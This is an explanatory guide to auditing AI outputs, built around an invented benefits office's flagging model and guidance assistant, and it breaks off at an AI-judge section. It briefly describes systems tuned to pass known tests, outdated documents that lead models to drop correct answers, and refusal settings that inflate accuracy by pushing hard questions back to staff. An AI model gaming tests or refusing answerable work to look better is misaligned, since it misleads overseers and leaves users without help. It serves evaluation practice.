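# Auditing AI systems with performance metrics and user feedback

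## What does it mean to audit an AI system's outputs?

An audit of an AI system's outputs is a documented check of what the system produces against stated criteria. The auditor takes a sample of outputs, compares each one with an answer that people have good reason to think is correct, and calculates measures such as accuracy. The auditor also asks people who use the outputs at work how reliable they are. Somebody, usually the organisation that runs the system, then has to act on the findings. The method suits systems that sort or predict, such as a program that picks out suspicious tax returns, and also systems that write text or code.

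Auditing is older than AI. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI audit as a comparison between how a system behaves and how it should behave.

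### Outputs, metrics and experts

An output is whatever the system returns for a given input, such as a label, a score, a ranked list, a paragraph or some code. The output that matters is the whole system's, because that is what reaches people. A chatbot's answer may depend on a search step, hidden instructions and a filter as well as on the language model, the program trained on large amounts of text that composes the wording. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a rule from aerospace audits that applies here, which is that finding faults in a whole system requires testing the whole system.

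A metric is a rule for turning a set of judged outputs into a number, such as dividing the number of correct outputs by the total. Most metrics need a reference answer, meaning the answer or label that the auditor compares the output with. Many authors call this ground truth, which Harvey and colleagues define as verifiable measurements about the real world. Most audits can't fully meet that definition, and the reference answer is often just the considered judgement of someone who knows the work.

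That person is a domain expert, someone whose own job is the task that the AI system performs or supports, such as a clinician, a tax officer or a software maintainer. ISO separates this role from the auditor's, so a technical expert contributes knowledge to the audit team but does not act as an auditor. A domain expert who uses the system at work is also a domain user. The difference matters because someone can know the rules well without ever having used the system while a worried claimant waits on the phone.

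### A benefits office with two systems

Take an invented benefits office that handles 10,000 new claims a month and uses two AI systems.

The flagging system gives each new claim a risk score and flags every claim above a cut-off. A caseworker reviews the flagged claims before any money goes out, and the rest go straight to payment. The output for each claim is therefore either flagged or not flagged. The office can change many of those outputs by moving the cut-off, without changing the model.

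If the system flags a claim with nothing wrong in it, the claimant waits, perhaps for rent money, and a caseworker spends an hour reviewing it needlessly. The caseworker discovers the mistake at the end of the review. The claimant notices the delay but can't tell that a computer caused it. If the system misses a claim that does contain an error, the office pays the wrong amount and may ask the claimant for the money back months later. Almost nobody notices a missed claim at the time, because no one reviews claims that the system didn't flag.

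When a caseworker types a question into the guidance assistant, the system searches the official guidance for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. A wrong answer can lead the caseworker to turn away someone who is entitled to help, or to give them the wrong deadline. An experienced caseworker may catch the mistake, but a new recruit, who probably relies on the assistant most, is less likely to. The claimant may find out only by appealing. Other failures do little harm. For example, if the assistant returns no answer, the caseworker sees that at once and looks up the rule.

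### Why text is harder to score than a label

Scoring the flagging system is simple once reference answers exist. A spreadsheet can compare whether each claim needed correcting with whether the system flagged it.

The guidance assistant's answers are harder to judge. Suppose a caseworker asks whether a claimant must report a new part-time job, and the (invented) guidance requires a report within ten working days unless the work is unpaid. Dozens of differently worded answers would be right. An answer that omits the deadline would be true but not very useful, and an accurate answer about full-time jobs may miss the question. The assistant could also give the right rule without any support from the passages it retrieved, in which case it was right by luck and may be wrong next time. *Evaluating and Auditing AI Outputs*, a teaching chapter, adds that the same question can produce a different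 answer on the next try, and that a wrong answer can be so fluent that a casual reader doesn't notice the error.

*Lessons from the Trenches* (2024) describes two common ways round this: turning questions into multiple choice, and searching the answer for text that matches the reference. Multiple choice tests a task that caseworkers never give the assistant. Text matching on "ten working days" would pass an answer stating that the claimant does *not* have to report the job within ten working days. Alternatively, a person or an AI judge (a language model that grades another system's outputs) can mark each answer against a rubric, a scoring guide that breaks quality into narrow questions, such as whether the rule is correct, whether the deadline is included and whether the cited passage supports the answer. Rubrics make marking more consistent, but marking still requires judgement.

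### Benchmarks, monitoring and paperwork

Three other activities look like audits and can supply evidence to one.

Developers publish benchmark scores, which come from running a model on a fixed set of test items so that people can compare it with other models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) notes that a language model often does the grading, which makes large-scale testing practical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sees a place for such tests where organisations are short of time, expertise or resources, though its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* notes that they cannot meet every objective. For the benefits office, their main weakness is that the developer does not know how the model will be used. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on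 AI Testing* (2025) separates verification, which checks whether a product matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. Validation requires knowing the user and the setting. The developer of the model inside the guidance assistant has probably never read the benefits guidance, so a high benchmark score is a fair reason to shortlist the model but weak evidence about the answers caseworkers will get.

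Live monitoring is the continuous measurement of a system in use. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* divides it into six categories, from whether the system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on people, and lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) would nearly merge them by making auditing a continuous statistical check for systems that break set limits on, for example, safety or fairness. The two still differ in practice. Monitoring software can count how many claims a system flags each hour and detect a sudden jump, but it usually cannot tell which flags were right, because nobody has yet worked out the right answers. In an audit, people work out those answers for a sample, and someone must respond to the findings.

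A review of paperwork examines policies, risk registers, training records and technical documentation. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes process audits from technology-oriented audits and uses "audit" alone to mean the technology-oriented kind. The benefits office could have an exemplary approval form for its guidance assistant even if the assistant misstates the deadline for appeals. Paperwork is still worth reading first. If it shows that the office last loaded new guidance in March, the auditor knows to ask about rules that changed in April.

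### Who audits, and what they can see

Papers disagree on what counts as an external auditor. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an external auditor is an outside party that the organisation hires, and a third-party auditor is one it does not hire. In *AI auditing* (2024), any auditor with a contract is internal, and only those without one are external. A consultancy that the benefits office pays is therefore external under the first definition and internal under the second. It is clearer to call an audit internal if the organisation's own staff do it, commissioned if the organisation pays outsiders to do it, and independent if the auditor has no contract with the organisation.

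What matters as much as the auditor's position is what the auditor can see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use terms from software testing. With black-box access an auditor can send inputs and read the outputs, and nothing more. White-box access opens up the model itself, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Grey-box access lies in between. They add outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training data, details of deployment and the developer's own test results. Vadlamani and colleagues match these levels to auditors, typically white-box for internal teams, grey-box for trusted outside auditors, grey- or white-box for regulators, and black-box for researchers and civil society. For an office that has bought its systems from a supplier, the picture looks roughly like this:

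| Auditor | Outputs | Logs of real use | The model | The users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Yes | Yes | Only what the supplier allows | Yes |
| Commissioned firm | Yes | If the contract allows | Sometimes, in part | If the contract allows |
| Regulator or public auditor | Yes | Often, on request | Sometimes | Often, on request |
| Journalists, academics, charities | Only if the public can reach the system | Rarely | Rarely | Those willing to talk |

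The first row shows that "internal" does not always mean full access. NIST observes that developers know the model well but seldom see how end users use it, while end users know the setting but lack technical insight. The last row is more restrictive than it looks because the public cannot query either of the office's systems, so a journalist would have to obtain records or find claimants.

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. No list of test questions can cover the vast number of possible inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can tune the system to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. This argument is strong when the auditor is looking for rare and dangerous failures. But to find out how often caseworkers get a correct answer, logs and user feedback are probably more useful than access to the model's weights, because the auditor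 can learn from them what people really asked and what happened next.

### The steps of an audit

ISO's steps for an audit are to initiate and plan it, collect and verify information, produce findings, write a report and follow up. An audit of AI outputs follows much the same steps, with some extra work in the middle.

An audit begins by stating what the system is used for and what claim will be tested. The claim needs to be specific enough that it could turn out to be false, such as "When caseworkers ask about changes of circumstances, the assistant gives an answer that is correct under current guidance and complete enough to act on." A claim like "The assistant is reliable" is too vague to be proved wrong. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) similarly builds each assessment around the organisation's own objectives.

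The auditor then picks criteria and thresholds before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that whatever the system scored was good enough. Thresholds should reflect how much harm each kind of error does. The office might accept five incomplete answers in a hundred, but no answer in the sample that would lead staff to refuse a valid claim. For the flagging system, the office needs separate limits for needless flags and missed claims, since the two errors hurt different people.

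The auditor next draws a sample because, as ISO notes, an audit has finite time and resources. Real questions from the assistant's logs are better than ones the auditor invents, and the sample should include unusual types of question as well as common ones. For the flagging system, the sample has to include claims the system did not flag, so that the audit can find any it should have flagged.

Domain experts now supply the reference answers. A caseworker reviews each sampled claim without knowing whether the system flagged it, so the flag cannot influence the verdict. A policy specialist writes what a correct answer to each sampled question must contain and which passage of the guidance supports it.

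Scoring compares outputs with references and produces the metrics. A careful auditor keeps the verdict on every case as well as the totals, because the later steps depend on them. The auditor also collects structured feedback, meaning judgements on a fixed form with defined categories, from the caseworkers who use the systems. Caseworkers report what the scores don't measure, including whether the answer settled the question, whether they checked the guidance anyway, and what they did next.

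Then someone has to read each error and compare the input, the output and the reference answer. Of ten wrong answers from the guidance assistant, four might have relied on withdrawn guidance, five might have occurred because the search step found the wrong passage, and one might have occurred because the model misread the right passage. The score is the same whatever the mix, but the first problem requires replacing the documents, the second fixing the search, and the third changing the model or its instructions.

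The audit report gives the system's version, the dates, the sample, the criteria and the results, along with any disagreement that the auditors and the office could not resolve. It also needs a verdict. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that people can act on an external audit only if it determines an outcome, such as a pass or a fail.

In follow-up, the office assigns each fault to a named person with a deadline, and then tests again. The new test should include the cases that failed, to see whether the repair worked, and fresh cases, to see whether it broke something else. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as models, surrounding software and user behaviour change, and they want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds.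 For the guidance assistant, those conditions would include the model version and the edition of the guidance it searches. When either changes, the office should run the test again rather than rely on the old score.

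## What do accuracy, precision, recall and relevance measure?

The benefits office's flagging system can correctly flag a claim that contains an error, correctly pass a sound claim, wrongly flag a sound claim, or miss a claim that contains an error. A confusion matrix is a table that counts these four outcomes. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims in a month, of which 100 contain an error. The system flags 480 claims, and 80 of those contain an error.

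| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Sound | 400 false positives (FP) | 9,500 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 480 | 9,520 | 10,000 |

The common metrics all come from these four numbers.

| Metric | Question it answers | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all claims did the system get right? | (TP + TN) / all claims | 9,580 / 10,000 = 95.8% |
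| Precision | What share of flagged claims contain an error? | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 480 = 16.7% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | What share of the claims with errors did it flag? | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Specificity | What share of sound claims did it leave alone? | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,500 / 9,900 = 96.0% |
| F1 | How good are precision and recall together? | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 580 = 0.28 |

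Two people can have correct facts about the same system and still judge it differently if one looks at precision and the other at recall. A caseworker who reviews the flagged claims finds nothing wrong in five out of six, and may decide from this low precision that the system is useless. The finance director, who worries about money paid out wrongly, may be delighted with its recall, because it catches four in five faulty claims.

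Accuracy is high here, but it is the least informative of these figures. A program that never flags anything would be right about all 9,900 sound claims, so it would score 99% and beat the real system while catching no errors. Sound claims outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so accuracy mostly measures how the system treats sound claims. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) work through almost the same case in *Performance metrics in machine learning* and show that balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, ranks the two programs correctly. For the benefits office, balanced accuracy would be 88% for the real system and 50% for the one that flags nothing.

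F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. The ordinary average of 16.7% and 80% is about 48%, which would hide the poor precision. But F1 ignores true negatives, and it depends on which outcome the auditor calls positive. In one example from Baygin and colleagues, swapping the labels raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.98 without changing a single prediction. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures on whether they reward correct probabilities and whether they either ignore the consequences of errors entirely or account for them properly. F1 was the only measure to fail both tests. It can still help a developer compare two versions of a system on the same cases, but the office can't use it to decide whether to adopt either one.

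When a system sorts cases into more than two categories, an auditor also has to choose how to average the scores. Baygin and colleagues give an example with three categories in which the average F1 is 0.89 if every case counts equally and 0.71 if every category counts equally. The rarest category had an F1 of only 0.44, but this barely lowered the first average because the category contained only 50 of the 1,000 cases.

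### Precision depends on the base rate

Now suppose a second office buys the same flagging system. Recall and specificity are the same as before, but 10% of this office's claims contain an error instead of 1%. Of 1,000 faulty claims the system flags 800. Of 9,000 sound claims it wrongly flags about 364. Precision is therefore 800 / 1,164, or about 69%, up from 16.7%, although the system is no better than it was. The general formula is:

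Precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

In an office where one claim in a thousand contained an error, the same formula gives a precision of about 2%. So a supplier can quote a precision figure that was measured correctly for one customer but is badly wrong for another.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this with real data. They had a program that detected economic announcements by looking for sudden jumps in the price of US stock-index futures, and they checked its detections against official release dates. They ran it on three sets of dates:

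| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Given the right base rate, the formula predicted a precision of 17.7% for the third row, while averaging the results from the first two rows would have given 95.5%. Huang and colleagues also explain why the early tests didn't reveal the problem. If nearly every test case is a real event, the program has hardly any chances to raise a false alarm, so a good score is almost no evidence of how often it would raise one if it had more chances.

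They argue that recall and the false alarm rate carry over between settings even though precision does not. That is a useful approximation, but by their own counts the program caught 90% of the announcements on the Federal Reserve calendar and only about two-thirds of those in the other two sets. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) models medical populations in which the causes of a disease occur in different proportions. Sensitivity and specificity did not stay the same in any of its scenarios, and in one scenario precision held steady while they changed.

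This could happen with benefits. If most errors at the first office are undeclared wages, which show up in payroll records, and most at the second are undeclared partners, which don't, recall will probably be lower at the second. Before the system arrives, the second office can use the formula for a rough estimate of how many reviews to expect. After that, it has to measure precision and recall on its own claims.

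### Thresholds, AUC and calibration

All these results depend on the decision threshold, which is the office's cut-off for the risk score. Take five claims:

| Claim | Score | Contains an error? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | No |
| C | 0.5 | Yes |
| D | 0.3 | No |
| E | 0.1 | No |

With a threshold of 0.8 the system flags only A, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. With a threshold of 0.4 it flags A, B and C, so precision falls to 67% and recall rises to 100%. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce recall, because it only adds flags, but it usually reduces precision. An auditor therefore needs to know the threshold to interpret a precision or recall figure.

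The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, measures how well the scores rank claims, whatever the threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of sound claims wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. The five claims make six such pairs. A scores higher than B, D and E, and C scores higher than D and E but lower than B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

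AUC does not change with the base rate if the distribution of scores stays the same among positive cases and among negative cases. Baygin and colleagues took a test set that was half positive and repeated each negative case 99 times, so that 1% of the cases were positive. The AUC stayed at 0.87, but average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, fell from 0.88 to 0.35. Some researchers conclude that AUC is misleading when positive cases are rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that AUC is meant to measure how well the scores separate the two groups, and does so. They add that no AUC is high enough to prove a model useful. An audit can avoid most of this argument by reporting AUC together with precision at the threshold in use, because the caseworkers' workload depends on that precision.

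Calibration measures how closely scores, read as probabilities, match the actual error rate. If the system gives 200 claims a score of 0.2, about 40 of them should contain an error. If only 10 do, a score of 0.2 is four times too high. AUC can't detect this because it depends only on the order of the scores, which wouldn't change if every score were halved.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the difference with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women it had an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but a doctor who believed the new numbers would treat almost every cancer as harmless.

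### When one error costs more than another

A missed claim and a needless review rarely do the same amount of harm, and the best threshold depends on how the two harms compare. At its present threshold the office has 400 needless reviews and 20 missed claims a month. If a lower threshold would cut the missed claims to 10 but raise the needless reviews to 900, the office would be accepting 50 more needless reviews for each missed claim it avoided. If a missed claim does as much harm as 20 needless reviews, lowering the threshold raises the total harm from the equivalent of 800 needless reviews to 1,100, and the office should keep its present threshold. If a missed claim does as much harm as 100 needless reviews, the total falls from 2,400 to 1,900, and the lower threshold is better. F1 falls from 0.28 to about 0.17 in both cases, so an office that chose its threshold by F1 would keep the present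 one however much harm a missed claim did.

With well-calibrated scores, the threshold follows directly from the costs:

Threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Each error is measured by how much worse it is than the correct decision. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm by this measure, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Doctors often use this threshold with ADNEX to decide who should have more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for every necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. More data on the model would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how bad each kind of mistake is. The tool's purpose also matters. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and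 endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI in eye disease, notes that a tool for monitoring patients can favour sensitivity, while a model that recommends surgery needs much higher precision.

Baygin and colleagues show how expensive the usual choices can be. In a simulated test with a base rate of 10%, they made each missed case cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. They chose the thresholds on one set of cases and applied them to another:

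| How they chose the threshold | Recall | Precision | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 78% | 70% | 473.5 |
| Default of 0.5 | 82% | 60% | 414.0 |
| Lowest cost | 92% | 44% | 279.5 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 95% | 35% | 274.0 |

The threshold with the best F1 had the highest cost. The threshold chosen for lowest cost had the second-lowest cost on the new cases, only slightly above the lowest, since a threshold tuned on one sample is seldom exactly the best for another.

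Net benefit, a measure used in medicine, accounts for the relative harms of missed cases and false positives. It is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, divided by the number of patients. With a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. ADNEX classified 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours as high-risk, so its net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44. Giving all 894 women the more extensive surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The model improves decisions at this threshold, but by less than a hospital might expect from its AUC of 0.91.

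Accuracy can fall when a model improves. Van Calster and colleagues adjusted ADNEX so that its probabilities matched the observed rates more closely. Sensitivity rose, but accuracy and F1 got noticeably worse, because neither measure gives extra weight to the cancers the model would otherwise have missed.

### Measuring search results

Auditors can score the guidance assistant's search step separately from the answers it writes. Someone first grades each passage for relevance. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a scale from 0 to 3 that comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests of search systems organised by NIST. A passage unrelated to the question gets 0, and one on the same subject that contains no part of the answer gets 1. A passage with at least part of the answer gets 2 if the answer is unclear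 or buried in other material, and 3 if the whole passage is devoted to the question. For longer questions, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe a scale from 0 to 4 based on how many parts of the question a passage covers.

Suppose the search returns three passages for the caseworker's question about a new part-time job, graded 3, 0 and 2. If the auditor counts grades of 2 and above as relevant, two of the top three results are relevant, so precision at 3 is 67%. If the guidance contains no other relevant passages, recall at 3 is 100%. Precision at k and recall at k are the same measures for the top k results.

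Precision at k is easy to understand and doesn't require anyone to find every relevant passage in the collection. But *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of a textbook on search, describes it as unstable and says it averages badly across questions. If only 8 relevant documents exist, even a perfect search can't score more than 40% for its top 20. Recall at k has the opposite problem, since a short list can't hold all the answers to a broad question. Upadhyay and colleagues report that in the human-graded 2025 TREC results, no search system's top 100 passages contained as much as a quarter of the relevant ones.

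Neither measure accounts for the order of results within the top k, which matters because people and language models may pay more attention to what comes first. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives earlier results more weight. It assigns each result a gain of 2^grade − 1, so grades of 3, 2 and 0 are worth 7, 3 and 0. It then divides each gain by log2(position + 1), which is 1 for the top result, about 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third. It adds up these discounted gains and divides the total by the total for the best possible order.

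- The actual order of 3, 0, 2 gives 7/1 + 0/1.58 + 3/2 = 8.5.
- The ideal order of 3, 2, 0 gives 7/1 + 3/1.58 + 0/2 = 8.89.
- nDCG is 8.5 / 8.89, or about 0.96.

If the search had returned the same passages in the order 0, 2, 3, precision at 3 would still be 67%, but nDCG would be 0.61. Calculating nDCG also requires knowing which relevant passages the search missed. If there were a second passage with a grade of 3 that the search didn't return, the original list's nDCG would drop from 0.96 to about 0.66. Some software uses the grade itself as the gain, which gives 0.94 for the original list, so the audit report should state the formula.

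### Relevant passages can be wrong

A passage can get a high relevance grade and still be false. Last year's page on part-time work may deserve a 3 on the scale above because it is entirely about the caseworker's question and contains a clear answer, even if the deadline in it has since changed.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by separating passages that contain the current answer from those that contain an outdated one and those that merely look similar to the question. Its questions are based on facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Adding outdated passages reduced the performance of several widely used language models by at least 20%, even when the search had also found the current answer. When the search found nothing useful, models tended to say they were unsure, but adding outdated passages made them much more likely to give a confident wrong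 answer.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether an old document can make a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where official sources had reversed their position. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly with no document. When they added a genuine but outdated document, without telling the model to trust it, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones and a Qwen model changed 37%. When they told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The newer GPT-5.5 also abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given a single outdated document.

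Giving models the dates of the document and the question helped only a little. In a separate test with 50 old rules, stating when each rule stopped applying worked far better, and the largest Qwen model then switched to the current answer every time. This suggests that the benefits office's guidance files should record when each rule ends. It also means that an auditor should grade whether each passage is current as well as whether it is relevant.

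### Measuring written answers

Auditors usually score several qualities of a written answer separately. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), Government Digital Service's account of the UK government's chatbot for official guidance, lists measures including groundedness, relevance, answer rate, factual accuracy and completeness. Suppose the assistant answers the question about part-time work with "Yes, the claimant must report the job within one month" and cites last year's page. The current rule gives the claimant ten working days to report a job and exempts unpaid work.

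| Quality | What the auditor asks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | Does it address the question? | Pass. It is about reporting a part-time job. |
| Groundedness | Does the retrieved text support it? | Pass. Last year's page gives a limit of one month. |
| Factual accuracy | Is it correct under the current rules? | Fail. The limit is now ten working days. |
| Completeness | Does it include everything the caseworker needs? | Fail. It omits the exception for unpaid work. |

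If the model had ignored the old page and given the current deadline from its training, the answer would have been accurate but ungrounded, and the caseworker could not have checked it against the citation. Groundedness is still worth measuring because it shows whether the model sticks to its sources, but it is a reliable guide to accuracy only when those sources are accurate.

Upadhyay and colleagues describe one way to measure groundedness. An assessor compares each sentence of an answer with the passage it cites and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has three sentences, the first with partial support, the second with full support and the third with no citation. The scores total 1.5. Citation precision divides that total by the two citations, giving 75%. Citation recall divides it by all three sentences, giving 50%, because a sentence with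 no citation scores zero even if it is true.

To measure completeness, TREC lists the separate facts a good answer would contain, marks some as vital and counts how many of the vital ones the answer being scored fully states. A list for the part-time job might have three vital facts: the claimant must report the job, the limit is ten working days, and unpaid work is exempt. The assistant's answer contains only the first, so it scores 33%.

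The names of these qualities vary. In the grading instructions in *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025), the relevance scale also covers correctness. A score of 2 is for a correct answer with nothing irrelevant in it, 1 for a useful answer with some irrelevant material, 0 for no answer and −1 for a response that fails to answer the question. The assistant's outdated answer is relevant under the definitions in the table above, but it would not earn the top mark on this scale.

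### Refusing to answer

Answer rate is the share of questions that the system answers, and it affects how to read every other score. Suppose the guidance assistant gets 100 questions, 70 easy and 30 hard. If it answers them all, it gets 66 of the easy ones and 12 of the hard ones right, so its accuracy is 78%. If the supplier changes the settings so that the assistant refuses every hard question, it still gets 66 of the 70 easy ones right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 94%, but caseworkers get 12 fewer correct answers.

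The change also prevents 18 wrong answers, so it may still be an improvement. The Government Digital Service considers a partial answer, or none, better than a misleading one. Ouyang and colleagues score answers with a similar preference, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a harmful one. On that scale, the assistant gets 56 points if it attempts everything and 62 if it refuses the hard questions. If a wrong answer scored −0.5 instead, it would get 67 points by attempting everything and 64 by refusing the hard questions.

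The assistant should refuse questions that the guidance doesn't cover, so an answer rate of 100% isn't the right target. The auditor should report the share of questions answered, the share of those answers that were correct, and how many of the refused questions the guidance covered. If it covered most of them, the higher accuracy has come from passing the harder work back to the caseworkers.

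## Who decides what counts as a correct answer?

Precision and recall can be calculated only if somebody already knows which claims contain errors. Each source of that knowledge has its own typical error.

| Source of the reference answer | Example at the benefits office | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Later events | A claimant wins an appeal | The event comes months later, and many people with a good case never appeal |
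| Official records | Payroll data show undeclared wages | The data omit cash work, and the flagging system may rely on the same data |
| One expert | A senior caseworker reviews the claim | A colleague might have decided differently, and nobody finds out |
| A panel | Three policy specialists vote on an answer | The vote hides the dissent, and all three may share a mistaken belief |
| A written rubric | A checklist asks for the deadline and the exemption | It misses any failure that its writer did not foresee |

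The system under audit can also affect the reference answers. If a flag leads a caseworker to correct a claim before payment, no overpayment happens, and an auditor who looks only at overpayments will count that flag as a false alarm.

A bigger problem is that the office may check only the claims that the system flagged. In the month described earlier, caseworkers reviewed only flagged claims, which included 80 of the 100 faulty ones. The office's records will therefore show 80 errors, all of them flagged, so recall will look like 100% when it is really 80%. If a better system then flags some of the other 20, the office will count those flags as mistakes because its records list the claims as sound. A lender has the same problem because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

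Including a random sample of unflagged claims in the audit avoids this, but it requires checking a very large number of claims. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about two errors, which is enough for only a very rough estimate.

### How much do experts agree?

Suppose two policy specialists, A and B, independently mark the same 100 answers from the guidance assistant.

| | B: correct | B: wrong | Total |
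|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| A: wrong | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, which sounds good. But each passes 93% of answers, so they would agree often even if they marked at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two specialists graded independently, both would pass an answer with probability 0.93 × 0.93 and both would fail it with probability 0.07 × 0.07, so they would agree about 87% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is low because at least one specialist called 12 answers wrong, and they agreed on only 2 of those. If they had agreed on 45 correct and 45 wrong answers, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would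 be 0.80. Because kappa depends on the mix of cases, an auditor should also publish the four counts.

Experts often disagree in real evaluations. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions, includes physicians' verdicts on whether answers meet set criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, although most cases had only two graders. Since 77% of all verdicts were passes, random marking at that rate would produce about 65% agreement. The actual agreement of roughly 78% therefore gives a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of a little under 0.4.

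Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians in overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest graders would barely reduce disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. An auditor can therefore prevent some disagreement by giving graders the full facts of each case, but probably not much, since missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

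In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in 44 occupations to compare pieces of work without telling them whether a person or an AI system had produced each one. Agreement between experts was 70.8%, on a measure that gives half credit when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Two experts who picked winners by tossing coins would score 50%.

Disagreement like this makes a score depend partly on who grades the answers. If A passes 85 of 100 answers and B disagrees with A on 20 of them, B's score for the assistant could be anywhere from 65% to 95%, depending on which 20 they are. A supplier that reports a rise from 85% to 88% may have improved its assistant or only switched to a more lenient grader. Disagreement also limits the flagging system's measured accuracy. If two reviewers disagree about 20 claims in 100, the system can match only one of them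 on each of those claims, so its average accuracy against the two cannot exceed 90%.

An audit report should therefore give each grader's score and list the contested cases. Some of these cases will show that the official guidance is unclear, which the office needs to know whatever it decides about the AI system.

### Criteria change as people read outputs

A rubric is meant to make graders more consistent, but people often don't know what they want from a system until they see its output. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem criteria drift. They watched nine professional developers use a tool that turns a person's grades into automatic checks. Most worked on the same task, in which a language model had to pick out the names of things mentioned in 100 tweets.

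Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants first required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most extracted items. One participant gave some outputs a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

This is awkward for an audit, because auditors ought to set the criteria before anyone sees the results. With a fixed rubric that covers the rule and the deadline, graders might pass an answer that would also have the caseworker request a form the office abolished last year. But if graders can revise the rubric as they go, they may lower the standard to fit what the system usually does, as those two participants did.

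A sensible compromise is to draft the rubric, revise it after a pilot batch, and then freeze it before grading a fresh sample. One study participant thought everyone should look at 20 or more examples first. If graders discover a new kind of failure after the rubric is frozen, they can either report it separately or re-mark the whole sample under the new rule. A study of nine people and one main task is enough to show that criteria drift happens, but not how often it would change an audit's verdict.

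### How an AI judge works

Suppose the benefits office wants to check 5,000 of the guidance assistant's answers, which is far more than its specialists have time to read. It could use an AI judge as follows:

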